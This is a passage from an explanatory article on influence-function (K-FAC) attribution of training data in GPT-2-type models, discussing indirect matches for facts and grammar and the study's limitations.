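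For facts on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two names, and 19% mentioned both. A sentence that mentions only Paris can make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a city. Some sentences stated the same relation for another pair, such as a different country's capital. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top ten. They overlap with the groups above because most of them mentioned a correct name. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

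The indirect matches are plausible, but nobody removed them and retrained the model to test their effect. Words such as "his" and the names of capitals are common in any corpus, so some of the matches would occur by chance. For grammar, the second model still had most of the indirect evidence but usually performed at about chance, so that evidence was rarely enough on its own.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, so they couldn't measure how much the rankings vary between runs. All the models are GPT-2-type, and the largest saw 5.6 billion tokens, compared with 160 billion in C4. For reflexives, top-ten precision was higher for the models trained on less data, and the related sentences became more common as training data grew. This fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that matches become more abstract in larger models. If this trend continues, counting exact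 matches will become a less useful test for large models, because more of the documents that influence an answer will lack the labelled pattern or fact.
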